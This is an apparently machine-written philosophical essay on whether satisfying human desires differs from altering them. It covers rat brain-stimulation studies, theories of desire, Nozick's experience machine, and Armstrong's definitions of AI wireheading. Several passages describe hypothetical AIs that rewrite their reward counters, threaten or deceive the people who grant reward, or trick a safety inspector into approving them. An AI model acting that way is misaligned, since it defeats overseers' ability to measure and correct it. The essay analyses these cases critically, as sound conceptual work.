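# Satisfying Desires and Altering Them: Whether Every Specification of Human Values Ends in Wireheading

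## What wireheading is, and what it means to satisfy a desire

Wireheading means obtaining the signal, feeling or record of success instead of the success it is supposed to indicate. The word first described people or animals running an electric current into the brain's reward system. Writers on artificial intelligence and well-being have since extended it to drugs, comforting illusions, forged exam marks and machines that falsify their own sensor readings, but they disagree about how far the term should extend. A sceptical argument underlies this disagreement. Giving people what they want and changing what they want may amount to the same thing, and if so, any system built to satisfy human values is wireheading people indirectly. Assessing this argument requires some facts about brains and some distinctions about desire.

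### Rats at the lever

James Olds and Peter Milner found the effect by accident at McGill University in the early 1950s. They were exploring a part of the rat's midbrain that controls sleep, and one electrode missed its target. HedWeb's *James Olds* reprints Olds's account from 1956. They gave the rat with that electrode a mild shock to the brain whenever it wandered into one corner of a large box, and it kept going back there. The next day, they drew it to a different corner within five minutes by giving it a shock for each step toward it. Later they kept food from the rat for 24 hours and put it on a T-shaped platform with mash in both arms. They gave it a shock halfway down the right arm, and it learned to go to that point and stopped there every time without going on to the food.

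In Olds and Milner's (1954) *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, rats controlled the current by pressing a lever. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, for three hours each press sent a brief pulse to the brain, and for the next thirty minutes the lever did nothing. The experimenters measured the share of 30-second intervals in which a rat pressed at least once. SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, give results for the 15 animals. The four with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, pressed in 75 to 92 per cent of intervals when the lever worked and in 6 to 21 per cent when it did not. Two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate, a relay for hearing, never pressed when the lever worked but did so in 21 to 31 per cent of intervals when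 it did not. Stimulation could therefore reward or punish, depending on where the electrode was.

The often-quoted hourly rates come from later work. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported that a rat whose pedal did nothing pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and five times or fewer in each hour after that. With an electrode in the most responsive part of the midbrain, the rate reached 7,000 an hour. One animal kept up more than 2,000 an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. Rats would also cross an electrified grid to reach the next lever, and they tolerated more pain for the current than rats that had gone a day without food would tolerate for a meal. Stimulation at other sites had a weaker effect. A rat with a septal electrode might press 1,000 times a day whether it had the lever for one hour or all day.

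Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, left one rat for twenty days with a lever that delivered brain stimulation. The rat averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or about 840,000 in total, and showed no sign of stopping when the experimenters ended the test.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy traces the term "wirehead" to these experiments. His *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) also repeats the popular story that the rats lose all interest in food, water and sleep and die early. That story fits these records badly, since Olds's animal slept, and Valenstein and Beer's could hardly have lived for twenty days without drinking. But rats do pursue the stimulation ahead of food and water, according to a modern review, *Dopamine and Beyond*. The word also appears in science fiction, most famously in Larry Niven's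 Known Space stories, where wireheads are addicts with a current feeding the brain's pleasure centre.

### Wanting, liking and approving

A rat that presses a lever 2,000 times an hour clearly wants something, but it is harder to tell whether the rat enjoys what it gets. Human patients are more useful on this question because they can describe what they feel.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode implanted in her right thalamus, deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. According to the report, as quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she noticed soon after the operation that the current also produced erotic sensations. These were strongest when she ran it continuously at 75 per cent of its maximum with frequent short bursts at full strength. She came to stimulate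 herself compulsively, and Portenoy and colleagues concluded that deep brain stimulation can be addictive. At least at the start, she both craved the stimulation and enjoyed it.

Heath (1963), in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, studied two patients who could stimulate their own brains and recorded what they said about it. His data indicated that patients will stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. This undercuts the natural reading of the rat experiments, because rapid lever pressing is poor evidence that an animal feels pleasure.

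Later neuroscience gives the split a physical basis. "Wanting", the pull that a reward or a reminder of it exerts, depends heavily on the brain chemical dopamine, while "liking", the pleasure of getting the reward, does not. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) describes the circuits for liking as small and fragile compared with the large, robust system for wanting, and suggests that this is one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. The essay *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* collects evidence that each can occur without the other. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, enjoy chocolate milk as much as other people do. Mice with raised dopamine work harder for sweet food but show no more sign of enjoying it. (Researchers judge an animal's enjoyment by reactions such as licking the lips, which rats and people share.)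 Rats deprived of salt for the first time in their lives immediately want very salty food, although they have never had occasion to like it.

An electrode that stimulates the brain's wanting system might keep someone pressing a lever indefinitely without making them happy. According to *Wireheading*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, most forms of wireheading that people now imagine may work this way, but one that produces real pleasure could still appear.

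Approval is different again, because to approve of a state is to endorse it on reflection, and people can enjoy what they do not endorse. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* provides some mild evidence from interviews with 18 patients. Seven had spells of elation, lasting about two days, after a change in the settings of their implants. Most of them enjoyed it and wished it had lasted longer, but two found their own energy and high spirits a bit too much. Five patients noticed a stronger libido, and they disagreed about whether to welcome it. People can also crave what they do not approve of, as many smokers do when they want the next cigarette and wish they didn't.

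The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson write "wanting" in quotation marks when they mean the urge that a cue sets off, and without them when they mean ordinary desire, which has a goal that a person could state. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* sets out the distinction. The rat at the lever may have only the urge, whereas theories of well-being, and most proposals about what an AI should aim at, are about desires with a statable goal.

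### When a desire counts as satisfied

Philosophers usually treat a desire as an attitude to a proposition, a way things might be, which they write as *p*. The standard view, which Farokhi Kakesh (2023) defends in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, is that a desire that *p* is satisfied if and only if *p* is the case. On this view, satisfaction doesn't depend on what the person feels or knows. Someone who wants a certain football team to win the World Cup has that desire satisfied when the team wins, even if they never hear about it.

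Felt satisfaction is the contentment that often comes with getting what one wanted, but a person can feel it without getting what they wanted. Farokhi Kakesh gives the example of a blindfolded person who wants chocolate cake and eats something else that tastes and smells exactly like it. The person is content, but the desire remains unsatisfied because they did not eat chocolate cake. The reverse also happens, when someone gets what they wanted and is disappointed.

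People seldom state their desires in full, so it is easier to satisfy a desire as stated than to give the person what they want. Suppose Jamie says he wants a Persian rug, and his mother gives him one made to hang on a wall. He protests because he wanted one for his living-room floor. Critics take the example to show that the standard view is wrong, since it implies that Jamie's desire is satisfied now that he has a Persian rug. Farokhi Kakesh keeps the standard view and attributes the problem to an ambiguity in the report of Jamie's desire.

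The second concerns desires that disappear. Derek wants to swim when the moon rises, provided that he still wants to by then. When the moon rises, he no longer wants to swim, so he doesn't. Most people would say that nothing has gone wrong for him. Farokhi Kakesh answers that Derek's earlier desire was still frustrated, because its content never came true, even though Derek doesn't feel frustrated. If that is right, removing a desire never satisfies it. On one rival account, a desire to eat is satisfied when eating ends it through the normal mechanisms of satiety, so an appetite-suppressing drug wouldn't satisfy it either.

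On a common view, desires differ from beliefs in their direction of fit. Beliefs are meant to match the world, while desires are satisfied when the world matches them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the example of a man shopping with a list, followed by a detective who writes down everything he buys. If the detective's list differs from the contents of the basket, the detective has made a mistake and should correct the list. If the shopper's list differs, he should change what is in the basket. If he instead crossed out "butter" and wrote "margarine" because he had picked up margarine, his list would match the basket, but he still wouldn't have the butter he set out to buy.

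Yampolskiy argues that unless something outside us validates our values, changing them to fit the world is as valid as changing the world to fit them. He grants that people strongly prefer changing the world, but adds that this preference could itself be modified. Direction of fit describes what would satisfy a desire, but it does not prove that anyone must keep the desire.

### Four ways to close the gap

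Suppose Marta's brother is seriously ill in another country, and she wants him to recover. Something could close the gap between her desire and the world, or seem to close it, at four different points.

| What changes | In Marta's case | Does her original desire come true? | What she feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | A treatment works and her brother recovers | Yes | Relief, once she hears |
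| The evidence | A forged letter from the hospital reports that he is well | No | Relief, for as long as the forgery holds |
| The feeling | A drug gives her the relief directly, though she knows he is ill | No | Relief |
| The desire | Something makes her stop caring, or makes her want him to be exactly as he is | No | No distress, perhaps contentment |

People most readily call the second and third ways wireheading, but the two affect Marta's mind differently. The forgery gives her a false belief, so learning the truth would undo its effect. The drug leaves her beliefs unchanged but stops them from affecting how she feels.

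The fourth way is the hard one, and it has two versions. If Marta merely stops caring, she has one fewer unsatisfied desire. If she instead comes to want her brother to be just as he is, she has a new desire, which is fully satisfied on the standard view because its content is true. Nobody has deceived her, either. A simple count of her current desires would show an improvement, even though her old desire, like Derek's, was never satisfied.

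The last three are not always frauds or harms. A truthful letter changes only the evidence, and if the brother has recovered, it is what Marta needs. Painkillers change feelings, and people who give up hopeless ambitions are often better off for it. Real cases also don't always fit into one row. If the electrode drives wanting more than liking, it may add little to the feeling and a good deal to the desire, even though it looks like the plainest example of changing the feeling. Olds noticed that a rat that had stopped pressing a lever that no longer delivered current, and had gone to sleep, would start again after a single free shock. The current seems to have created the desire as well as satisfied it.

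### Two definitions for agents in general

No one has found a pleasure centre in a machine, so applying the word "wireheading" to AI requires a definition that doesn't depend on one. This section compares two attempts at such a definition.

The broader definition rests on the idea of counterfeit utility. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how much an agent prefers it. An agent can only score its own picture of the world, and it usually does so with a simpler stand-in for what it is after, much as pleasure stands in for the things that kept our ancestors alive. On this definition, an agent is wireheaded when it systematically exploits a gap between its true utility, calculated from reality, and the substitute utility it calculates from its picture. Yampolskiy lists everyday parallels, including forged banknotes, bribed teachers and product reviews paid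 for by the manufacturer.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, thinks this definition is too broad. In *Defining AI wireheading* he imagines an AI whose task is to raise air pressure and whose reward depends on barometer readings. The AI is clearly wireheading if it rewrites its reward counter, threatens the people who decide on the reward, seizes the barometers, or builds a small dome around each one and pumps in air. If it fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, it has done something terrible, but it really has raised the pressure. Under the broader definition, even this could count as wireheading if the AI's model of the world was too coarse to specify which gases the air should contain.

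Armstrong defines wireheading in terms of a goal, which may be unstated, and a narrow channel that someone intends as a measure of it. An agent wireheads if it manipulates the channel instead of moving towards the goal, so that the channel stops measuring what it should. "Narrow" means much smaller than the thing measured, as a barometer is much smaller than the atmosphere. Armstrong admits that this leaves the boundary blurred. An AI meant to raise air pressure is clearly wireheading if it builds small pressurised domes around the barometers, but this gradually ceases to be true as the domes grow and merge into one that covers the planet. He treats wireheading as one kind of a broader failure, usually called Goodhart's law, in which an agent pursues a proxy at the expense of what the proxy stood for. A school that drills its pupils for a test is an example of the broader failure, but it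 normally does too much real teaching to count as wireheading. Whether an act is wireheading also depends on the goal. An AI whose whole purpose is to keep a button pressed does not wirehead by pressing it.

Of Marta's four cases, neither definition counts curing her brother as wireheading, though the broader one sometimes includes changes to the world that Armstrong would call a different kind of failure. Both definitions cover tampering with the evidence, as agents do in formal models where they feed themselves false observations. Both can also cover the drug, if relief is supposed to track how her brother is doing.

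The broader definition doesn't settle whether changing a desire is wireheading until someone specifies which utility is the true one. An operation to remove Marta's concern opens a gap between true and substitute utility if what she wants now determines her true utility, but not if what she will want afterwards does. Armstrong's definition is hard to apply because a narrow channel has to measure something, and Marta's desires resemble one only in being small enough to fit inside her head. A barometer should match the weather, so it has the direction of fit of a belief, whereas Marta's desire that her brother recover doesn't measure anything.

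If an AI consults Marta's desires as evidence of something further, such as what would be good for her, then altering them is tampering with a measuring instrument. One commenter on Armstrong's post lists the preferences of a user who gives feedback among the things an agent might tamper with, along with its reward function and its observations. But if the AI's goal is simply for Marta to have what she wants, her desires are part of the goal, and an AI that changes them changes its target without falsifying any measurement.

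## The argument that every way of satisfying us is wireheading

A short version of the sceptical argument appears in a LessWrong comment thread from late 2010. *Recommended Reading for Friendly AI Research*, the post that started the thread, lists textbooks for people who want to work on Friendly AI, an older name for AI whose goals are good for humanity. Most cover logic, algebra or set theory, and one reader asked what they had to do with building an AI. The reply was that nobody yet knew how to define the goal, and that learning to solve the wrong problem efficiently was pointless. A commenter then suggested a shortcut. If a system could predict how a person would feel in any state of affairs, it could work out which utopia people would be most enthusiastic about.

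### Predicting how people would feel

After someone objected that predicting feelings doesn't help, another commenter offered a more careful version. It starts with a function, feel(x), that predicts how people feel in situation x. On its own, this would favour putting an electrode in the brain, if the electrode is as pleasant as people imagine. So the commenter added a second quantity, how people feel when they are told about the situation, since someone might be blissful with the electrode but horrified to hear that they were about to get it.

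The full proposal is to simulate telling a person about situation X, about how they would feel in X, and about every other possible situation. The system records the reaction, repeats this for every X, and ranks the results. The commenter thought the ranking might be something like the person's preferences. One problem was that the simulated person would have to hold all possible situations in mind, and might report only that they were exhausted.

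The reply was that the highest-scoring description would be "a wireheading stimulus". The procedure turns descriptions into reactions, so a search through all possible descriptions will find the one that produces the strongest reaction, whether or not it describes a good life. In terms of Armstrong's definition, the simulated listener is a narrow channel that the search manipulates. The reply's other point was that an AI has to evaluate whole possible worlds, which contain far more data than a person could take in.

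The proposer accepted the point about data but doubted that any verbal description could affect them the way a wire in the brain would. That doubt is reasonable for ordinary prose, but the search only has to find one such description, and the proposer conceded that if one exists, it might be enough to make the method fail.

### The argument in steps

A third writer questioned the distinction everyone else was relying on, between a world that satisfies what we want and a direct change to what we want. The writer asked why it matters if the "wire" is an elaborate social order instead of a connection to the brain, and concluded that all solutions to the Friendly AI problem are a form of wireheading. Another commenter replied that wireheaded creatures would lose out to those that kept reproducing, and the third writer answered that an AI could secure our survival as well. With its assumptions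 filled in, the third writer's argument runs as follows.

1. Nothing outside us makes one goal better than another, so the only goals an AI could have reason to pursue on our behalf are goals we want it to pursue.
2. To pursue what we want is to satisfy our desires.
3. An AI can satisfy our desires by changing the world to fit them or by changing them to fit the world, and no difference between the two matters.
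4. Changing people's desires directly, so that they fit the world, is wireheading.
5. Therefore every goal an AI could have reason to pursue on our behalf is a form of wireheading.

Premise 3 needs to be revised. On the standard view of satisfaction, a surgeon who removes Marta's desire for her brother's recovery doesn't satisfy that desire. So the sceptic must mean that both methods leave people with satisfied desires, even if these are not the desires they started with.

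If meeting people's wants doesn't differ in any important way from altering them, one could just as well conclude that wireheading is a perfectly good way of giving people what they want. "Wireheading" works as a criticism because people think the wirehead misses out on something. Anyone who accepts premise 3 denies this, so the conclusion shouldn't alarm them.

Still, the argument has persuaded people, partly because it can be read in three ways. It may mean only that any solution we want is one we want, which is trivial. It may mean that all anyone ever wants is the feeling of satisfaction. Or it may mean that a satisfied want is equally good however it came to be satisfied.

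### Wanting a goal and being its subject

"What possible goal could we want pursued other than the one which we want?" the sceptic asked. There is none, but this only shows whose goal it is, not what the goal is about. Marta chose every book in her flat, but it doesn't follow that the books are about her choices. Similarly, her desire that her brother recover is about him, even though she is the one who has it.

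Belief works similarly. A commenter in the thread pointed out that people can know things only through their own sense of being convinced, since no oracle will tell them whether they are right. That is true, but an engineer's conviction that a bridge will hold is about the bridge, and she was wrong if it falls down.

The same commenter then made a proposal that shows what happens when someone loses sight of this. The commenter reasoned that researchers will keep studying Friendly AI until they reach a mental state C, in which they are convinced that they have the answer. The proposal was to define C formally and build a system that provably pursues only the creation of C, which would give progress a measurable criterion. But a drug or a skilful enough piece of sophistry might also produce C. The researchers wanted a correct answer, and their conviction was supposed to be a sign that they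 had found one, so building a machine to pursue the conviction itself is a plain case of wireheading.

One reply in the thread to the worry about sophistry is that an AI's answers need only be more trustworthy than a human's. This might be a fair standard for an adviser that is trying to get things right, but a system that aims only to convince people has no reason to meet it.

### Whether we only want to feel satisfied

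One comment in the thread makes the bolder claim that if our minds are deterministic machines in a universe without objective value, then all our goals are merely elaborate ways of making ourselves feel content. This is close to psychological hedonism, the theory that people ultimately want only their own pleasure or relief from pain. (Psychological egoism is the broader theory that people ultimately want only their own good, whatever that is.) If hedonism is true, premise 3 seems much more plausible, because an operation could give Marta the same relief as her brother's recovery.

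The claim sounds more obvious than it is because "satisfy" has two meanings. "People want their desires satisfied" sounds like a truism if it means that people want the things they want, but it is a controversial psychological claim if it means that they want the feeling of satisfaction.

The classic argument against hedonism comes from Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, in his *Fifteen Sermons* of 1726. Butler agreed that people enjoy getting what they want, but argued that this enjoyment depends on their having wanted the thing itself. Eating food pleases a hungry person and swallowing a stone does not, because the person has an appetite only for food. Someone who wanted nothing except pleasure would therefore have very little to take pleasure in. Joel Feinberg's essay *Psychological Egoism* (1958) makes the same point with an imaginary man called Jones, who wants only to be happy. Because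 Jones has no interest in sport, nature or learning, it's hard to see how he could become happy.

A current theory of pleasure gives a more exact version. According to the philosopher Chris Heathwood, being pleased that something is so consists in wanting it to be so and believing that it is, so Marta couldn't be pleased about her brother's recovery unless she wanted him to recover. Declan Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, rejects Heathwood's theory because someone can have the desire and the belief without the pleasure. In one of his examples, Barbara wants to keep watching a game and knows that she is watching it, but depression has left her numb. But Smithies allows that being pleased about something may require both the desire and the belief, and Butler's argument needs only the claim that it requires the desire.

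Hedonists have a good reply, which Elliott Sober set out in *Hedonism and Butler's Stone* (1992). Even if enjoying a meal requires a desire for food, people may want food only because eating is pleasant, much as they want money for what it will buy. Butler showed that the desire comes before the pleasure of satisfying it, but not that the desire has no further purpose.

Electrodes raise a second difficulty for Butler. Portenoy and colleagues described a pain patient who noticed by accident that her implant produced erotic sensations, so she can hardly have needed a prior desire for the current to enjoy it. Butler's claim is more plausible for being pleased *that* something has happened than for pleasant sensations.

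So Butler's argument shows that people's pleasure at getting what they want doesn't imply that they wanted it for the sake of the pleasure. This doesn't refute hedonism, because whether they did is a question about how minds work. The evidence that wanting can occur without liking, as in the salt-deprived rats, counts somewhat against hedonism. A hedonist could answer that the rats are seeking relief from an unpleasant state. That is possible, but a theory becomes hard to test if it explains every counterexample by assuming some unnoticed relief.

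Wanting can also be defined without mentioning feelings. In another LessWrong discussion, *why no wireheading*, a commenter suggests imagining an agent that knows itself perfectly and can predict what it will do. The agent wants whatever it predicts it would choose. On this definition, a person who would turn down a lifetime on the wire wants something the wire doesn't supply, however pleasant the wire would be.

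Smithies's own theory doesn't support the hedonist, even though it explains desire in terms of pleasure. In his view, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure in it when you imagine it, or displeasure when you imagine its absence. He holds that this is compatible with wanting many things besides pleasure for their own sake, as people do. His example is Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, who loves Demetrius and is not loved back. It pleases her to imagine him returning her love, and it pains her that he doesn't. She wants Demetrius to love her, even if her desire consists of a disposition to feel pleasure.

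Even if hedonism were true, the sceptic's conclusion wouldn't follow. If felt satisfaction is the only thing people ultimately want, then it is success and not just a sign of it, so a machine that supplies it directly hasn't replaced success with something else. Premise 4 would then be false, and the electrode would be an efficient way of giving people what they wanted.

### Whether it matters how a want comes to be met

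The most serious version of the argument is that satisfied wants are what is good for people, and that it makes no difference how the wants and the world came to match. This version includes no claim about what people really want.

Some respectable theories of well-being seem to imply this. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) describes the simplest form of desire satisfactionism, which holds that what is good in itself for people is getting what they want, and that what makes things go worse for them is wanting something that isn't so. That statement doesn't exclude desires that somebody produced on purpose. The same problem arises for preference utilitarianism, the moral theory that we should maximise the overall satisfaction of preferences. Alexandra Zinke, a philosopher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, observes that we could in principle do this in two ways, by altering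 the facts to fit the preferences or by altering the preferences to fit the facts. Utilitarians usually discuss only changes to the facts.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much the equivalence depends on the details. Marta's desire for her brother's recovery has a strength of 10, and a desire counts as plus its strength if satisfied and minus its strength if not.

| What happens | Marta's score afterwards |
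|---|---|
| Her brother stays ill and she still wants him to recover | −10 |
| He recovers | +10 |
| He stays ill and she stops caring | 0 |
| He stays ill and she comes to want him as he is, with strength 10 | +10 |
| He stays ill and she comes to want him as he is, with strength 20 | +20 |

Removing Marta's desire scores lower than curing her brother. Replacing it with an equally strong desire for things as they are scores the same as the cure, and replacing it with a stronger one scores higher. Heathwood reports that most or all desire theorists think satisfying a stronger desire is more beneficial, so the result in the last row is not just an artifact of the scoring. Anyone who accepts this simple count has to say that it may be best for Marta to leave her brother ill and operate on her to change what she wants.

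One reply to the sceptic is that the new desire doesn't count in Marta's favour, and philosophers disagree about whether a desire created together with its satisfaction benefits anyone. But even if it does, the sceptic has a problem, because under premise 1 we should pursue what people want. Marta wants her brother to recover. She doesn't want a high score, or at least that isn't what she wants in wanting him to recover. If an AI offered her the treatment or the operation, she would choose the treatment on the basis of that desire. An AI that is indifferent between them is following a rule for scoring her desires, not doing what she wants. The sceptic's own tautology, that the only goal we could want is the one we want, counts against treating the two as equivalent.

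The same thought answers the question about the social order. When treatment cures Marta's brother, a long chain of causes runs through doctors, drugs and telephone calls before it ends in her relief. Although one could call this chain an elaborate wire to her brain, it includes her brother's recovery, which is what she cared about. A forged letter would produce the relief without the recovery. The length and complexity of the chain don't matter. The same reasoning applies to the sceptic's remark about status. A person who wants the respect of colleagues has it only if the colleagues actually respect them, and an audience of paid flatterers would bypass that respect.

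This doesn't make it wrong in general to change what people want. Zinke argues that it sometimes seems morally right to satisfy preferences by changing them, although a global change in someone's preferences does not necessarily seem right. She thinks the real difficulty is telling the acceptable cases from the others. A theory based only on well-being may not help much. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* considers a man who could take a pill that would replace his desires and raise his subjective well-being. None of his beliefs about his life afterwards would be false. If subjective well-being is all that matters, it would be best for him to take the pill, even if frustrating his original desires does him some harm. People who find this unacceptable need to value something besides how he feels.

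### The inspector and the button

If wireheading always involves missing the real goal, someone has to say what the real goal is. In *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, a short post that preceded his narrower definition, Stuart Armstrong (2019) argues that there is no natural category of wireheading, and that an act is wireheading only relative to a goal somebody wanted to achieve.

His example is an AI under test. A human presses a button if the AI seems to behave well, and the AI's reward depends entirely on that press. The AI tricks the human into pressing the button, which looks like a clear case of wireheading. But suppose the human is a meddlesome government inspector, and the AI's makers want him to press the button so that he will go away. Then the AI has done exactly what its makers wanted. The software and the behaviour are the same in both versions, but the button press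 was a proxy for good behaviour in the first and the goal itself in the second.

The inspector would presumably see it differently. He came to find out whether the AI was safe, and by his standard the press of the button is a forged certificate. So the two versions can describe a single event, and whether it counts as wireheading depends on whose purpose we have in mind. (Nor does the absence of wireheading make the trick acceptable, since the AI has still deceived an official.)

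In the comments, a user called avturchin tried to define wireheading without relying on anyone's purpose. Under this definition, an agent wireheads when it gains direct access to its own reward function and sets it to the maximum, so that nothing in the outside world affects it any more. An engineer could check this without knowing what the agent was for. Armstrong replied that the definition needs an extra assumption, that a maximal reward isn't what we actually want. The reward function is part of the world too, and somebody might want it set to the maximum.

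Another commenter, Gordon Seidoh Worley, extended the point to people. Heroin users often know that they are giving up other things for a good feeling, and they do it because they want to. Worley wrote that to them this feels like getting what they want. It looks like wireheading only to an observer who judges their values by some other standard, such as what evolution "intended" pleasure for. Worley concluded that wireheading exists only as long as you think your values can rest on something true.

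Armstrong mostly agreed, but he pointed out that addicts prefer not to have heroin at other moments. He said he was a much milder addict, of things like the news, and had done things while knowing, before, during and after, that he didn't want to do them. This weakens Worley's conclusion, because someone who takes heroin against their own settled wishes is wireheading by their own standard, and no outside judge is needed. Worley's description does fit a user who endorses the habit on reflection, though it's unclear how common such people are.

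Armstrong's point that what counts as wireheading depends on the beholder is the best reason to reject the sceptic's conclusion that every solution is wireheading. A word can depend on the beholder without applying to everything. Whether a dose of medicine is too large depends on the patient, but for any given patient there is a right answer. Likewise, once someone fixes a goal, some actions achieve it and others only produce the signs of achieving it. Calling every solution wireheading therefore implies that even a solution that achieves the goal fails to achieve it.

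A correct specification of human values is free of wireheading by definition, because the specified goal is what we want and an AI has no gap between the two to exploit. (A badly built AI might still fail to pursue the goal it was given.) But this does not help us recognise a correct specification. The software and the behaviour can be identical in a case of wireheading and a case of success, so a tester cannot tell them apart without also knowing something about what people value. Armstrong suspects that the same is true of several other safety properties, including low impact (keeping an AI's side effects small) and corrigibility (letting people correct the AI). He wrote that the more he worked on these, the more convinced he became that they need at least a partial specification of our values.

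### Desires that nobody chose

The sceptic also makes a point that doesn't depend on the bad premises. Marta did not choose to love her brother. Her love came from growing up with him and, presumably, from her genes and her parents. All her other existing desires also arose without her permission. If it is objectionable for an AI to give her a desire she didn't choose, it's not obvious why the desires she already has should carry so much authority.

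One answer is that a desire is not defective just because the person did not choose it. Nobody could choose all of their desires, because they would need some desires to choose with. Marta can also judge a proposed change only by her present desires, so ignoring them because of their history would leave her no way to judge anything.

A better answer looks at what the causes of a desire select for. Marta's childhood made her care about her brother whether or not he would stay healthy, which is why the desire can go unsatisfied and why it moves her to help him. A machine that maximised her score would choose a desire *because* the world already met it. This difference is real, but in many human cases it is one of degree. Advertisers create wants that their clients can supply, and people with few opportunities often learn to want little. An elaborate social order can meet people's wants partly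 by shaping them, and the sceptic's comparison with a wire fits such an order uncomfortably well. If we object to the machine, we should probably object to some of these influences too.

More data about people can't settle which desires should count either. One participant in the 2010 thread thought that you wouldn't know how to begin building a Friendly AI even if you had a million uploads (working copies of human minds in a computer) and an oracle that could answer questions about endless experiments on them. People are the only sufficiently detailed source of information about what people want, but someone has to decide how to interpret that information. "Satisfy human desires" is therefore an incomplete goal for an AI until someone specifies whose desires count, at what time, and which ways of changing them are allowed.

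## The experience machine: pleasant experience without real success

The experience machine, a thought experiment from the American philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, gives people the experience of success at anything they like, without the success. It is the best-known case in which nobody's desires change, which makes it easier to set aside disputes about which desires should count.

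### Three machines

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, supposes that neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain so that you think and feel you are writing a great novel or making a friend, while you actually float in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. While inside, you think everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so you don't need to stay out to look after them. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

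Marta's brother is ill abroad, and the machine would change both her evidence about him and how she feels. She would see him walk through the door and be overjoyed, while he was still lying in a hospital bed.

Nozick thought that we would refuse, for three reasons. We want to do things, and often we want the experience of doing something only because we want to do it. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought there was no answer to the question of whether someone who had been in the tank for years was brave, kind or witty. Finally, the machine confines us to a world that people have made up, with no contact with anything deeper. (He thought this helped to explain why people argue so fiercely about psychedelic drugs, which look like small experience machines to some and like a route to a deeper reality to others.)

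Nozick then described two more machines, which most discussions leave out. The transformation machine turns you into any kind of person you would like to be, as long as you would still be you. It answers the objection about character, because a coward who uses it really becomes brave. But Nozick was sure that nobody would use it and then enter the experience machine. If he is right, something matters to us besides our experiences and our characters.

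The result machine produces in the world any result you would have produced, and adds your contribution to any joint project. If Marta would have found a treatment after ten years of research, the machine supplies the treatment and her brother gets better. Nozick gave no firm verdict on the result machine. He was most disturbed that all these machines live our lives for us, and he suggested that we may want to live them ourselves, in contact with reality.

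The result machine comes close to the sceptic's "elaborate wire", because a device stands between people and everything they get, but the results are real. Marta wanted her brother to recover, and he has. The machine fails only with desires that are partly about the person who has them. A novelist who wants to write a great novel doesn't get what she wants if a machine writes it for her, even if every word is the one she would have chosen. So a helper that could bring about any outcome might satisfy most of Marta's desires and few of the novelist's. That would be a real loss for the novelist, but it would be wireheading only if someone passed the book off as her own work.

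### What the machine counts against

Nozick argues mainly against hedonism about well-being, the theory that pleasure is the only thing that is good for us in itself. This differs from psychological hedonism, which is about what people want. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, reduces the argument to two premises: plugging in would not be best for you, and hedonism implies that it would be. On his reading, Nozick asks whether you would plug in only in order to help you see that the first premise is true. The argument could therefore still hold even if people refuse the machine for silly reasons.

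Nozick returned to the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989), where the choice lasts for life, and trustworthy beings from another galaxy run it. He also described a case that needs no technology, in which a child will grow up proud of her art, but critics will laugh at her behind her back, her partner will cheat on her, and her own children will secretly detest her. She will never find out. Few parents would wish this life for their child, however happy she was.

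Desire satisfactionism seems to give the right answer about both cases. The machine neither changes people's desires nor satisfies them. Someone in the tank who wants real friends has none, so the theory implies that they are badly off, however cheerful they feel. But the machine is still a problem for one variant of the theory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, some theorists hold that what benefits people is *believing* that they are getting what they want, and the machine gives them that belief.

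But the standard theory has its own problem with the experience machine, because some people would like to plug in. Suppose Tom wants the experience of being a great explorer with a strength of 10, and wants to do some actual exploring with a strength of 2. On the simple count from Marta's case, he scores +8 in the tank and −12 in a quiet office job. On the standard theory, then, he should get into the tank. It isn't clear that he would be wireheading, since the experience is most of what he wanted.

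Bramble thinks we feel that people who want to plug into the machine are mistaken about what is best for them, and not just about their own preferences. Nozick held the same view. He wrote that connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it is important. If so, the machine counts against both hedonism and desire satisfactionism.

A defender of the desire theory could fairly reply that when we pity Tom, we are projecting our own wants onto him. But if our judgements about other people's lives only reflect what we want for ourselves, the judgement that hedonism is false becomes suspect too.

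A further objection concerns people who don't yet want to plug in. Suppose hypnosis could make Marta care about nothing except pleasant experiences. The tank would then satisfy all her desires, which ordinary life rarely does, so a desire satisfactionist seems to have a reason to recommend hypnosis followed by the tank. The objection depends on whether people benefit from satisfying desires they acquired in order to have them satisfied. It also requires a second device to change desires. Tom's case is harder for the theory because he already has his desires.

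### What people choose when someone asks them

For decades philosophers mostly assumed that nearly everyone would refuse the machine. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking people whether they would leave the machine if they were already in it, and Dan Weijers tested several variants in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). Cosker-Rowland (2017) altered one of Weijers's variants in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, and Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared the machine with a pill.

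| Study | The choice | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's 1974 offer | 16% of 79 |
| Hindriks and Douven | A short version of Nozick's offer | 29% |
| De Brigard | You are already inside and know nothing about your real life | 46% of 24 |
| De Brigard | You are already inside and are really in a maximum-security prison | 87% of 24 |
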